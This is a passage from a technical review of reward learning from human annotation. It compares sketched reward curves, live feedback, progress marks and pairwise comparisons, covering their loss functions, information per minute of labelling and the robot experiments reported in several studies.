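Booth and Narayanan then tested the full repair method on a subjective quality, the violence in five Hollywood films. They chose one film from each level of the 1-to-5 violence scale used by Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews films for families. Crowd workers rated each clip with the arrow keys on a bounded scale, and the researchers had aligned the resulting curves by time warping. For comparison, they also averaged the same selected and aligned curves without the repair.

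Comparing a curve with a film's single official rating requires reducing the curve to one number. With the highest point of each curve as that number, the Spearman correlation with the official ratings was 0.15 for the averaged curves and 0.95 for the repaired ones. The averaged curves did badly because they came close to the top of the scale in every film, although the instructions reserved the top for extreme violence. Workers seem to have stretched the scale to fit whatever clip they saw, and averaging over more workers would not have removed this error.

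The size of the improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a random ranking of five films has a 4% chance of a correlation of 0.9 or more. The five official ratings all differ, so the correlation must be a multiple of 0.1 unless some films tie on their repaired peaks. A correlation of 0.95 arises when two pairs of neighbouring films tie, so the repaired peaks may have separated the films into only three groups.

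The highest point is also an unfavourable choice for the averaged curves, because it keeps only the part of the scale where none of them had room left to rise. It is also unclear whether people sum up a recording by its peak. In the theatre study by Metallinou and Narayanan, annotators' overall ratings were closer to the mean of their own curves than to the maximum. Booth and Narayanan also tried the minimum, mean, median and sum, and the repaired curves did better each time. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one lucky choice, but all five tests used the same five films and the same curves. The repaired curves' better result with the minimum is also odd, since a film's calmest moment should reveal little about how violent it is.

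A bigger problem is that the correct ranking of the films may have come almost entirely from the comparisons. There were 53,301 possible pairs, which implies 327 excerpts. Booth and Narayanan collected 20,000 comparisons, so each excerpt took part in about 120. They drew the pairs at random from all five films, so most pairs would have contained excerpts from two different films. Comparing those is almost a direct vote on which film is more violent, and it could have ranked the films correctly even if the original curves had put the cuts in arbitrary places.

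They stopped collecting comparisons when another 5,000 changed the results little; every film's new curve had a correlation above 0.8 with its previous version. This is a sensible test of whether the curves are stable, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

Agreement among the original curves was low or even negative for some clips, and Booth and Narayanan conclude that the workers had no consensus about how violence changed in those clips. In one clip from *The Hustle*, the method kept only three of the ten curves, so its "majority" view came from a minority of the workers. Booth and Narayanan also acknowledge that they tested only the summary of each film, and that the shape of the repaired curves over time still needs to be validated.

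A reward model needs the shape of the curve within each film. A useful control would be to cut the films into excerpts at random, collect the same number of comparisons and rebuild the curves from those comparisons. If the new curves ranked the films equally well, the original annotations would have contributed little to the result. To test the shape, new viewers could compare moments within the same film that the original annotators had not singled out and that were not used in the repair.

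## Turning curves into a reward model: regression or ranking

A reward model can learn from an annotation curve in two ways. In regression, it learns to predict the value the annotator drew for each frame. In ranking, it only has to put the frames in the same order as the curve does. Regression makes sense if a given value means the same thing in every curve, and ranking makes sense if only the rises and falls are reliable.

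Regression usually minimises the mean squared error,

L = (1/N) Σ (r(x) − s(x))²,

where s(x) is the annotator's value for frame x, r(x) is the model's prediction and N is the number of frames. Suppose an annotator gives 0.3 to a frame where the gripper reaches for the green object and 0.7 to a later frame where it holds the object over the red one. If the model predicts 0.50 and 0.55, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.0225. Raising the second prediction to 0.65 cuts its error to 0.0025, but the first frame still costs 0.04. A ranking loss can already be zero at that point, because the later frame now scores clearly higher.

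Squared error pulls the prediction towards the average of the values that people gave to similar frames. If one annotator always draws 0.2 higher than another and both label the same kinds of episodes, the average is a reasonable compromise. But if the annotator who draws higher happens to label most of the episodes with small red objects, the network may learn that a small red object is itself a sign of progress. Ranking frames only within an episode avoids this, since both values in every comparison come from one curve drawn by one person.

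*Rewarding DINO*, which learns from rewards computed in a simulator, also gives a theoretical argument for ranking. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding a constant, doesn't change which policy is best, so the order of the rewards should matter more than their absolute scale. But this argument only justifies ignoring scale and offset, while a ranking loss also permits uneven stretching, such as the squaring that changed which segment had the higher total in the earlier example.

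### The losses for sketched curves

Cabi and colleagues chose ranking because their annotators agreed on the order of moments within an episode but used the overall scale inconsistently. Their ranking loss takes two frames, x and x′, from the same episode and applies only if the annotator drew x′ more than 0.2 higher than x:

L_rank = max(0, r(x) − r(x′) + 0.1).

The prediction for the better frame has to be at least 0.1 higher than the prediction for the worse one, and the penalty equals any shortfall. For the two frames above, sketched at 0.3 and 0.7 but predicted at 0.50 and 0.55, the penalty is 0.50 − 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.05.

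Order within an episode doesn't show whether the robot ever reached its goal, so a second loss uses the green success zone at the top of the chart:

L_success = max(0, 0.9 − r(x)) if s(x) is above 0.85,  
L_success = max(0, r(x) − 0.7) if s(x) is below 0.85.

A frame sketched at 0.9 but predicted at 0.8 has a penalty of 0.1. The total loss is L_rank + 10 · L_success, so this mistake adds 1.0 to it, twenty times as much as the ranking mistake.

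The success loss gives the scale a fixed point that all episodes share. When this loss is zero, the reward for every frame of a finished stack is at least 0.2 higher than for any unfinished frame. The reward for an object jammed just short of the goal is then at most 0.7 per step, even if the annotator drew 0.8. This reduces but doesn't remove the risk that a robot benefits from waiting near the goal.

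Below the success zone, the losses only loosely constrain the spacing of the rewards. For three unfinished frames sketched at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the losses penalise neither predictions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 nor predictions of 0.1, 0.55 and 0.7. The policy maximises a sum of these predictions, so the difference in spacing can affect what the robot does.

The ranking loss also isn't purely ordinal, because the 0.2 threshold applies to differences in height. A step drawn from 0.3 to 0.6 produces a comparison, but a cautious annotator who uses half the range might draw the same step from 0.3 to 0.45, which produces none. The threshold does exclude idle stretches, where the line only wobbles.

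### Robots trained on sketches

Cabi and colleagues collected sketches of 894 episodes for lifting the green object, 1,201 for stacking it on the red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. They used about 90% for training and the rest for validation. The stacking sketches cover only about 3% of the roughly 38,000 stored episodes with rigid objects, and the reward model supplied the rewards for all of those episodes. Some sketches covered human demonstrations, about 15% of which failed, so the demonstrations couldn't all be counted as successes.

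The researchers tested the lifting and stacking policies under three conditions:

| Condition | Lifting | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: rectangular green blocks, large red objects near the centre | 80% | 60% |
| Hard: more varied objects, smaller red ones in varied places | 80% | 40% |
| Unseen: green objects that were not in the training data | 50% | 40% |

The robot also lifted the cloth in 74% of 50 attempts. Each of the three conditions in the table had only ten starting arrangements. If the robot tried each arrangement once, its 60% for stacking is six successes in ten, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%.

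The success rates also depended on the training data and the learning algorithm. The stacking policy failed every time in the normal condition when it was trained with the same reward function but only on stacking episodes. A simpler learning algorithm reduced the success rate for lifting from 80% to 30%. Cabi and colleagues did not train a robot on any other type of label or fit the sketches by regression. Their results therefore show that sketches and ranking can work on a real robot, but not that either is better than the alternatives.

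Early reward models often gave high scores to unwanted behaviour, and the policies learned to exploit these errors, which Cabi and colleagues call delusions. To correct a delusion, an annotator sketched reward curves for some of the episodes where it appeared, and the researchers retrained the reward model and then the policy. This typically took two or three rounds per task. In the first round of stacking, the robot picked up the green object and dropped it. In the second it tried to stack the object, and in the third it succeeded.

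A dense label helps with such repairs because the annotator can lower the line at exactly the moments that the model overrated. But the ranking loss can use those lower values only if the episode also contains a better moment. Suppose the arm pushes the green object against the basket wall for 20 seconds, the model predicts 0.6 throughout, and the annotator draws a flat line at 0.1. No two frames have labels that differ by more than 0.2, so there are no pairs to rank, and 0.6 is already below the limit of 0.7 for unfinished frames. The sketch therefore has no direct effect on the prediction, whereas regression would push the prediction down to 0.1.

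Cabi and colleagues also tried a faster cycle, in which a person corrected the reward model while the robot was learning to insert a USB key. They began with 100 sketched demonstrations, and the annotator added about 65 sketches during training. The robot's success rate, averaged over three runs, passed 80% within eight hours. Unlike the stacking result, this one doesn't depend on a large store of earlier episodes, because the policy started from scratch.

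### Fitting the heights of a sketch

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* used regression instead. The agent had to eat up to three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, without touching certain blocks. To avoid dangerous trial and error, the researchers first trained a network to imitate the arena, using recordings of people carefully exploring it. Contractors then sketched rewards for short videos that this network generated.

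The sketches ran from −1 to 1. Annotators were told to base the height on the distance to the nearest visible apple and to use negative values close to a hazard. The researchers trained the reward model on single frames with mean squared error. Because most frames showed neither an apple nor a hazard nearby, a model could have had a fairly low error by always predicting a value near zero. The researchers therefore filled 40% of each training batch with frames sketched at 0.7 or above, 30% with frames at −0.5 or below, and 30% with the rest.

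They collected the sketches in two rounds. The first 500 covered videos of random behaviour. For the next 200, they searched the learned simulator for the behaviour that the reward model scored highest or lowest, and had a contractor sketch the results. This exposed the reward model's errors before an agent could exploit them, whereas Cabi and colleagues had to wait until a policy exploited such errors. Performance stopped improving after roughly 250 sketches.

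Rewarding an agent for being close to an apple has a common flaw, which is that the agent does best by standing next to the apple without eating it. The researchers added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or lower within 15 steps, usually because the agent had eaten the apple and it had disappeared. This rule works only if 0.7 and 0.1 have fixed meanings. If a model were trained only on order, its prediction might drop from 0.5 to 0.2 at the same moment, and the agent would get no bonus.

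In the arena with an open edge, the agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true rewards, ate all three but fell off more than 900 times while learning. The sketch-trained method reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the people who recorded the exploration caused all the remaining ones by mistake. In the arena with the blocks, it was the only method that could do the task.

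Conditions here favoured regression because one contractor drew all the sketches in each round, which left few personal scales to reconcile, and the instructions defined what the heights should mean. The study didn't test ranking on the same sketches, but it shows that regression can work when a project controls the scale in advance.

### Regression on live feedback

Live feedback offers less control over the scale. In GUIDE, the hovering experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues used regression to train a network for each of the 50 people, which took over giving feedback after the live phase. This assumes that a single rule links behaviour to feedback for the whole session. GUIDE shows examples of the networks' predictions on new behaviour but does not report their accuracy.

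Besides the gain of up to 30% in success rate, the agents in the two maze games needed only half as long as ordinary reinforcement learning to reach the same level. In bowling, all the methods performed about equally well. GUIDE's advantage over Deep TAMER, which used discrete human feedback, doesn't show how much dense feedback helps, because only GUIDE plans ahead and adds the game's own reward for finding the treasure or catching the opponent. To isolate the effect of density, the researchers could have run GUIDE with its hovering values rounded to −1, 0 or 1 and recorded only occasionally.

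### From live values to local comparisons

Ji and Chen used the same recordings to compare regression and ranking more directly. Their method, Pref-GUIDE, leaves the live phase unchanged and replaces only the reward model that takes over afterwards. Each sample in the recordings is a short clip of the agent's behaviour with one feedback value. Pref-GUIDE slides a five-second window of ten consecutive samples along each person's feedback and compares all 45 pairs of clips within each window. It labels the clip with the higher value as preferred, or records no preference if the values differ by less than 5% of the scale's range. A reward model then learns from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula.

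On a scale from −1 to 1, a tie margin of 5% of the range is 0.1, so a clip rated 0.6 beats one rated 0.2 but ties with one rated 0.55. If the person becomes stricter later in the session, they might rate two clips similar to the first pair 0.1 and −0.3. A regression model would then be trained on both 0.6 and 0.1 for nearly the same behaviour, and would predict about 0.35. The local comparison favours the first clip in both pairs.

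Ten minutes of feedback contain 1,200 samples, which the sliding window turns into about 53,600 comparisons, counting repeats. This adds no human judgement, though Ji and Chen present it as a way to get more training data from each value. Two neighbouring samples occur together in nine windows, but two samples 4.5 seconds apart occur together in only one, so the repeats mostly give extra weight to pairs of clips that are most alike.

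The conversion also discards information. A hovering value that rises from 0.20 to 0.35 produces the same label as one that rises from −0.8 to 0.9. If a person holds the mouse at −0.8 for a minute because the agent is stuck, every comparison inside that minute is a tie. The reward model can learn that being stuck is bad only from the few seconds around each change, so correct timing matters more. Zhang and colleagues shifted everyone's feedback by the same one or two seconds, and a one-second error is large in a five-second window.

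After the live phase, the agents trained with the learned reward for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in each maze game. For the 15 people with the best scores on cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE's regression in all three games. For all 50 people, it fell slightly below regression in the treasure hunt. So ranking doesn't make up for poor feedback, and it may even worsen the effects, since a careless movement of more than 5% counts as a full preference.

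Ji and Chen solved this by voting: each of the 50 people's reward models compares every pair of clips, and the share of votes becomes the label. If 35 models score clip A higher and 15 score clip B higher, the label is 0.7 in favour of A. Ji and Chen then train a final reward model on these labels. With voting, the method did best in every game, both for the top 15 people and for all 50, and it beat an expert-designed dense reward in both maze games.

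This advantage comes partly from using feedback from 50 people, while GUIDE's regression used feedback from one. As a control, Ji and Chen trained a single model on everyone's comparisons together. It did better than voting in bowling but worse in the maze games, so the amount of feedback doesn't explain the whole gain. They didn't test regression in the same way, by averaging the predictions of 50 regression models after putting them on a common scale, so we can't say how much of the improvement comes from ranking and how much from combining people's feedback.

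The 15 people with the lowest cognitive test scores made up 30% of the group and cast between 29% and 30% of the winning votes in each game. Their models therefore agreed with the majority about as often as everyone else's, even though agents trained on the top scorers' feedback did better with the other methods.

### Do people's standards drift?

Pref-GUIDE uses short windows on the assumption that people raise their standards as the agent improves. Besides the maps of similar clips described earlier, Ji and Chen give examples from one participant. They picked eight clips in each game, found the most similar clip at least 100 steps away for each, and showed that the two had received very different feedback. Many of the pairs look nearly identical.

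These examples are good evidence that live feedback is inconsistent, which is itself a problem for regression. They are weak evidence of drift, because they leave out similar clips that are close in time. If those clips also received very different values, the cause would be noise or lag rather than a changing standard. If there is drift, the later of two clips showing the same behaviour should tend to get the lower value, and the gap should grow with the time between them. Ji and Chen have the data to check this for all 50 people but don't report such a test.

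Their experiments with parts of the method removed are somewhat more informative. When they compared clips from anywhere in the session instead of clips within five seconds of each other, the agents did worse. Ordinary noise would affect near and distant pairs equally, so the drop suggests that something changes over longer periods. That could be the person's standard or the situation they are judging. Episodes in the treasure hunt last at most 15 seconds, so clips from the same window often show the same maze, which makes them easier to compare even for a person whose standard never changes.

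The dog-training experiments described earlier are better evidence that feedback depends on how well the learner has been doing, because people in them saw the same step after different histories. Standards could therefore plausibly have drifted in GUIDE too. For choosing a training method, why feedback becomes inconsistent matters less than how quickly it does, and Ji and Chen report results only for five-second windows.

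### Marking progress and mistakes

If only the rises and falls are dependable, annotators could record just those instead of drawing a whole curve. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) used this approach for an agent in a simulated house. A person asked the agent questions or gave it instructions, such as to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. Annotators moved back and forth through the recording and marked moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. They made about 14 marks per five-minute episode, and 5.1 million marks over 364,690 episodes.

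Abramson and colleagues had considered asking people which of two episodes was better, but the episodes had different rooms, tasks and conversations, which made them hard to compare. Comparing moments within one episode avoids this. Their reward model gives each moment t a utility U(t), based on everything up to that point, and learns from pairs of moments t₁ < t₂:

- If there are only positive marks between them, the penalty is −ln σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)).
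- If there are only negative marks, it is −ln σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)).
- If there are no marks, it is C · (U(t₂) − U(t₁))², which keeps the utility level.
- If there are marks of both kinds, the program skips the pair.

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and C is a constant weight.

Suppose an annotator marks progress at 8 seconds, when a gripper closes on an object, and a mistake at 12 seconds, when the object slips out. The utility should then be higher at 10 seconds than at 5. If the model gives 0.2 at 5 seconds and 0.7 at 10, the penalty is 0.47, and it would shrink to 0.13 if the difference between the two values grew to 2. The utility should also be lower at 13 seconds than at 10. The marks don't indicate whether it should be higher at 13 seconds than at 5, which would mean that a failed grasp is better than none.

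This scheme tolerates small timing errors. A mark made at 8.5 seconds instead of 8 still lies between 5 and 10 seconds, so it produces the same comparison. The delay affects only pairs with one moment between 8 and 8.5 seconds.

The agent's reward was the change in utility from one step to the next, so mistakes earned negative reward and making no progress earned none. In live sessions with people, the trained agent succeeded 89% of the time, which was 93% of the human rate, and did significantly better than an agent trained only by imitation. For a tower-building task, Abramson and colleagues collected new annotations of the improved agent's behaviour and trained again, after which the agent scored better than people did.

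They also trained a model to predict whether each step was marked positive, negative or not at all. An agent trained on these predictions did better than imitation alone but significantly worse than one trained on the comparisons. Few tests have trained both kinds of reward model on the same human labels, and this one favours ranking. But predicting marks is harder than fitting a smooth curve, because a prediction one step off counts as wrong. The rewards were also sampled from the model's predicted probabilities, which made them noisier. The result is therefore weak evidence about regression on sketches.

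Marks also have no magnitude, so picking up the right object can count as much as finishing the task. Abramson and colleagues warn that annotators may judge only what is easy to see at the moment, which would make the agent short-sighted. If the agent has to take apart the wrong tower before building the right one, annotators may mark every removed block as a mistake, and the agent may learn to leave the wrong tower standing.

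### Why order needs an anchor

Most recent robot reward models order frames by time instead of by human annotation. According to the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), they assume that later frames of a successful demonstration show more progress, and some reverse or repeat frames to imitate setbacks and pauses. Human judgement is useful where time order is misleading. For example, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 interventions in which people corrected a robot. They assumed that the robot's behaviour had either worsened until the person intervened or improved and then worsened, and turned either pattern into comparisons between earlier and later moments. These comparisons helped predict when people would intervene, but comparing the correction with the robot's original plan was better for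 inferring the person's goal.

Another survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), notes that relative judgements are easier to collect than accurate progress scores but do not directly provide a usable reward. In *Event2Reward*, for example, annotators mark when a robot stalls, loses progress or recovers, but they don't assign progress values. Those values come from ordinary successful demonstrations, where a frame halfway through counts as 0.5. The annotators' marks constrain how the predictions change. If a cup falls from the gripper, the predicted progress must be lower after the fall than before it by some margin. With an illustrative margin of 0.1 and predictions of 0.60 before the fall and 0.55 after it, the drop is 0.05 too small, and the penalty is the square of that shortfall, 0.0025.

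The researchers continued training the same model on both kinds of label or on only one. They then measured how often it ordered frames correctly in failed episodes and how much its predictions varied within an episode.

| Training labels | Correct order in failed episodes | Average range of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Time in successful demonstrations | 42% | 0.593 |
| Order around marked events | 59% | 0.002 |
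| Both | 54% | 0.510 |

Training on order alone gave the most correct rankings, but the predictions hardly varied, so the robot would have received almost no reward for making progress. This is probably because several of the constraints only require that progress not rise, and a constant prediction meets them. With both kinds of label, robots in four simulated tasks had an average success rate of 36.7% over training, compared with 19.6% for time labels alone. To check whether the extra episodes explained the improvement, the researchers kept them in training but switched off the penalty for wrong order, and the rate was 19.1%.

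In reward sketching, the green zone ties rewards to an absolute scale, because finished frames must score at least 0.9 and unfinished ones at most 0.7. Pref-GUIDE's comparisons determine only differences between clips, so adding the same constant to every predicted reward would fit them equally well. That constant can affect behaviour in the maze games, where finding the treasure or catching the opponent ends the episode. A positive constant rewards the agent for every step it delays, while a negative one pushes it to finish sooner.

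## How much information a curve carries for the time it takes

The number of frame pairs that a sketched curve puts in order overstates how much information the curve carries, because the order of nearly all the pairs follows from a handful of judgements. A sketch of a 200-step episode gives every frame a height, so it implies an order for 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. Comparing those pairs one at a time, at four seconds each, would take 22 hours, whereas the sketch takes about a minute.

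Suppose an annotator draws a curve for the stacking episode with only three levels: low for the first 8 seconds, halfway up while the gripper holds the green object, and at the top from 15 seconds on. The levels last 80, 70 and 50 frames, so 80 × 70 + 80 × 50 + 70 × 50 = 13,100 pairs of frames differ in height. The two times when the level changes and the order of the three levels determine which frame is higher in every one of these pairs.

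### Counting in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of N equally likely possibilities gives log₂ N bits. If the annotator times the two changes to the nearest second, there are 171 ways to place them in a 20-second episode and 6 ways to order the levels. That makes 1,026 possible curves, or 10 bits. Timing the changes only to the nearest two seconds gives 7.8 bits.

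More complicated curves carry more information, but not vastly more. Ranking 200 heights, even with no smoothness, would give log₂(200!), or about 1,245 bits. This is far less than one bit per pair, because an annotator who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. Real curves are smooth, and by the earlier estimates of effective sample size, their 200 values may be worth only five or ten independent ones. Ranking ten independent values gives about 22 bits.

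A two-way comparison carries at most one bit, and less if annotators make mistakes. If they answer correctly with probability p, whichever answer is right, the information is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At 75% accuracy this is 0.19 bits, so five such answers carry about as much information as one answer that is certain to be right. The formula also holds only if the two answers were equally likely beforehand. If the reward model already predicts the answer with 99% confidence, even a perfect answer adds only 0.08 bits on average.

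A comparison can provide more than one bit if annotators also indicate how much better one option is. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), reward functions learned from graded answers fitted held-out data better than those learned from a coarser choice. However, annotators use grading scales differently, a problem that comparisons without grades avoid.

### How often comparisons are wrong

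Comparisons can be very noisy. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people judged which of two chatbot answers was more helpful, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. Their choices matched the original dataset's labels only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers who made the dataset had reported agreeing with their own annotators 63% of the time.

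Krippendorff's alpha among the new annotators was 0.25. If each answer in a pair was better half the time, two people agreed about 62.5% of the time. Suppose every pair has a correct choice, and each person independently finds it with probability p. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 62.5% when p is 75%. Under these assumptions, each label carried the 0.19 bits calculated above.

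Text preferences are not a close model for robot episodes. Some of the disagreement was probably about what counts as helpful, so there may have been no correct choice. The annotators also had to read 356 words per item on average, and could see the text only by moving a mouse over it. It is much easier to tell whether a robot has stacked an object.

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 42 people to compare 115 pairs of episodes in which a simulated robot arm moved a can from a table to a bin. Ten of the pairs were repeats. People who saw only the two videos gave the same answer to a repeated pair 79% of the time, compared with 89% for people whose interface marked events such as collisions and showed how unusual an episode was.

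If inconsistency comes only from random slips, and we ignore the option of calling a pair equal, these figures imply that people gave their considered answer 88% and 94% of the time. This is well above the 75% for chatbot answers, but repeating one's own judgement is easier than matching someone else's. The robot comparisons were fairly hard, though, because every episode succeeded and people had to choose on grounds such as safety and efficiency.

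Training results also indicate how much noise there is. Christiano and colleagues found that, on simulated robot tasks, human comparisons were typically between half as efficient and just as efficient as error-free simulated ones. On one task human comparisons worked better than simulated ones, apparently because people had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright.

### What a minute buys

The apple-collecting study, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, gives the most complete record of sketching time. One contractor drew 500 sketches in eight hours, producing about 20,000 reward values, or 42 values per minute at 58 seconds per sketch. A second round of 200 sketches took two hours, or 36 seconds each. The paper also reports about 90 seconds per sketch, which doesn't match either total, so one minute per sketch is only a rough average.

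Comparisons are much quicker than curves. Christiano and colleagues report that people took three to five seconds to compare two clips of one or two seconds each. Lyu and colleagues used robot episodes of up to eight seconds, and a comparison took 11.7 seconds with the plain interface and 16.3 seconds with the other interface.

The table puts these labels on one scale. It assumes that the sketch has three levels, contains no errors and takes 58 seconds for a 20-second episode. It also assumes that a short comparison takes four seconds and that no label repeats information from another.

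| Label | Labels per minute | Bits per label | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch, timed to the nearest second | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Short clips compared, 75% correct | 15 | 0.19 | 2.8 |
| Short clips compared, 95% correct | 15 | 0.71 | 11 |
| Whole episodes compared, plain interface | 5.1 | 0.47 | 2.4 |
| Whole episodes compared, aided interface | 3.7 | 0.68 | 2.5 |

The sketch carries three to four times as much information per minute as comparisons that are 75% correct, but it loses that advantage if people get about 94% of short comparisons right. The two interfaces for whole episodes yield almost the same information per minute, because the extra care increased information and time by about the same proportion.

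The assumption about sketching time matters most. The contractor's clips had only 50 steps. If a 200-step sketch takes four times as long, it gives 2.6 bits per minute, slightly less than comparisons that are 75% correct. Sketching a robot episode probably takes closer to one minute. In *Grana*, 12 annotators who scored progress numerically needed 2.6 minutes per minute of video, which would be 52 seconds for a 20-second episode. The sketching speed reported by Cabi and colleagues also implies a minute or less.

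Other kinds of dense label can take less time or far more. The *Grana* annotators needed 1.5 minutes per minute of video to mark subtask boundaries and poor or failed actions, and 1.1 minutes to mark the boundaries alone. The *RoboGaze* (2026) annotators marked events in generated robot videos to a tenth of a second and described each one, and a single pass took them about 24 times as long as the video. At that rate, a 20-second episode would take eight minutes.

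In *ARM*, each annotator labelled 250 samples in an eight-hour shift when marking only progress, regress or no change, compared with 100 when dividing the task into subtasks. But in *Grana*, subtask boundaries were the quickest labels to produce. The towel-folding task in *ARM* had eight stages, which may have made its boundaries slower to mark. Annotation time depends heavily on the instructions, so one study's figure is a poor guide to how long annotation will take in another.

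Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons take roughly five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents each. At the same wage, a 58-second sketch costs about 12 cents.

### Information within and between episodes

Two labels can carry the same number of bits about different things. A curve shows when something happened. If the object slips out of the gripper at 12 seconds, the curve drops there, and identifying that second among 20 equally likely ones takes 4.3 bits. A comparison with a better episode doesn't mark the moment, so the reward model has to infer it from many other comparisons.

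The same is true of success marks. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) point out in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* that an episode marked as successful has at least one frame that shows success, but the mark doesn't identify which. They describe labels for every step as precise but laborious to produce.

Curves are much weaker for comparing frames from different episodes. Suppose a project has sketches of 500 episodes with 200 frames each. The 100,000 frames form about 5 billion pairs, but only about 10 million of these, or 0.2%, lie within a single episode. The sketches help compare the other pairs only to the extent that heights mean the same thing in different curves. The green success zone provides one shared reference point, but it doesn't help compare two failures. If one annotator gives a dropped object a peak of 0.4 and another gives a clumsy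 push a peak of 0.5, we can't tell from the curves which attempt was better. One person could compare the two videos in well under a minute.

A project can collect both kinds of information. *Robometer* (2026) trains one model on progress within trajectories and on comparisons between them, so that progress anchors the rewards while comparisons capture finer differences in quality. Its progress labels for expert demonstrations are the fraction of time elapsed, but human sketches could replace them.

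*Tell me why* (2024) proposes another option, which is to ask annotators which parts of the compared trajectories were better or worse. It acknowledges that this takes more mental effort than just choosing a trajectory, but argues that people would need to give less feedback overall because learning is faster. Its experiments used a simulated annotator, so they measured how many labels the method saves but not how much longer each label takes a person.

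### Fatigue and attention

Both kinds of work are tedious. The apple-collecting study describes its annotation tasks as extremely monotonous, and its contractors reported mild motion sickness in one round because the interface responded slowly. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had each compared 36 pairs, and several described boredom or mental exhaustion. In the main study, people got faster as the session went on. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to practice, but fatigue may also have made people hurry.

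Annotators may also decide before they have seen everything. In the chatbot study, people skipped more words towards the ends of answers, especially in the answer they rejected. The study found no link between how much people read and how often they agreed, so skipping may do little harm when one answer is clearly worse. Skipping the end of a robot episode could be riskier, because a stack may collapse in the last second. An annotator who sketches a curve has to go through the whole episode, though not necessarily attentively.

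People are poor judges of their own reliability. The two groups that compared robot episodes were about equally confident, although one was significantly more consistent. One person in the interviews had missed a can hitting the table. Showing annotators some items more than once is therefore a better check on their reliability than asking how sure they are.

Each comparison also has a fixed time overhead. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand what was happening in a short clip, and that beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly linearly with clip length. Longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame, so the team used the shortest clips for which judging time had begun to grow steadily. Someone who draws a curve for a 20-second episode has to work out what is happening only once.

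### Which episodes to label

The value of a label also depends on what the episode shows. In the apple-collecting study, the 500 clips in the first round came from random behaviour, and only about 10 showed the agent eating an apple. At that 2% rate, marking whether the agent ate an apple gives 0.14 bits per clip, or about 71 bits for all 500. A sketch can also record the agent approaching an apple without reaching it, so it is particularly useful when successes are rare.

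Demonstrations have the opposite problem. If 85% of them succeed, as in the data that Cabi and colleagues used, a success mark gives only 0.61 bits. A curve also shows when the success happened. Konyushkova and colleagues note that people often annotate demonstrations first because they show the most informative behaviour, but demonstrations alone would leave the reward model with few examples of failure. This is one reason why Cabi and colleagues also sketched episodes from other tasks.

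Long episodes can take up much of the labelling time. In *RoboGaze*, the 14% of clips longer than 40 seconds took nearly half of it. More labels of the same kind also bring diminishing returns. In the apple-collecting study, performance levelled off after roughly 250 sketches, which account for less than four of the ten hours of work.

For comparisons, an algorithm can select the pairs predicted to be most informative. This sped up learning in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several reward models' predictions disagreed, and found that in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. They describe their measure of uncertainty as crude, which may be one reason. Another possible reason is that the pairs a model is least certain about are often hard for people too. Participants in the robot interviews struggled most with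 similar episodes. When annotators are nearly guessing, a pair that could provide a full bit provides much less.

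## Experiments that compare dense labels with sparse ones

Finding out whether dense labels are worth the effort requires training robots on both dense and sparse labels, because estimates in bits may count information in a curve that a robot can't use. In a fair test, the same annotators would label the same episodes both ways, spending equal time on each kind of label. The same learning algorithm would then train a policy on each set of labels, and the researchers would judge the labels by how well the policies perform. As of December 2026, no published study seems to meet all five conditions, though several come close enough to be informative.

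### What a fair test would need

"Same episodes" and "equal time" conflict if taken literally. At the speeds given earlier, an annotator can make about 60 sketches or 300 comparisons of whole episodes in an hour. Limiting the comparisons to the 60 sketched episodes would remove their advantage of covering more behaviour. Both kinds of label should therefore draw on the same pool of episodes, and annotators should cover as many as the time allows.

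Each annotator should give both kinds of label, with half starting with sketches and half with comparisons. The hour should include reading the instructions and correcting mistakes. The same algorithm should train the policy in both cases, but each kind of label needs a reward-model loss that suits it, because a network can't fit a success mark the way it fits a curve. The researchers should spend equal effort tuning each loss.

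Researchers also need about 80 attempts with each final policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 60% and 80%. They need several training runs per label type too, because two runs on the same labels can produce quite different policies.

### Step labels against success marks

The 2020 study by Konyushkova and colleagues is an early and fairly direct test. A simulated robot arm had four tasks, which were to put an object into a box, insert an object, slide an object and stack a banana. The true reward was 1 at steps where the task was done and 0 at all others. The researchers had about 8,000 recorded episodes per task and could use half of them to train reward models. The dense labels gave the true reward at every step of some successful episodes. The sparse labels only marked episodes as successful, without showing when the success came.

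| Task | Episodes with step labels | Episodes with success labels |
|---|---|---|
| Put into box | 28 | 181 |
| Insertion | 16 | 199 |
| Slide | 19 | 206 |
| Stack banana | 47 | 371 |

In the most successful method for the sparse labels, the researchers first assumed that success came at a fixed time in each successful episode. They labelled earlier steps as failures and later steps as successes, and they labelled every step of the unlabelled episodes as a failure. They then split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model's predictions to relabel the other half. Repeating this several times made the outcome less sensitive to the initial settings.

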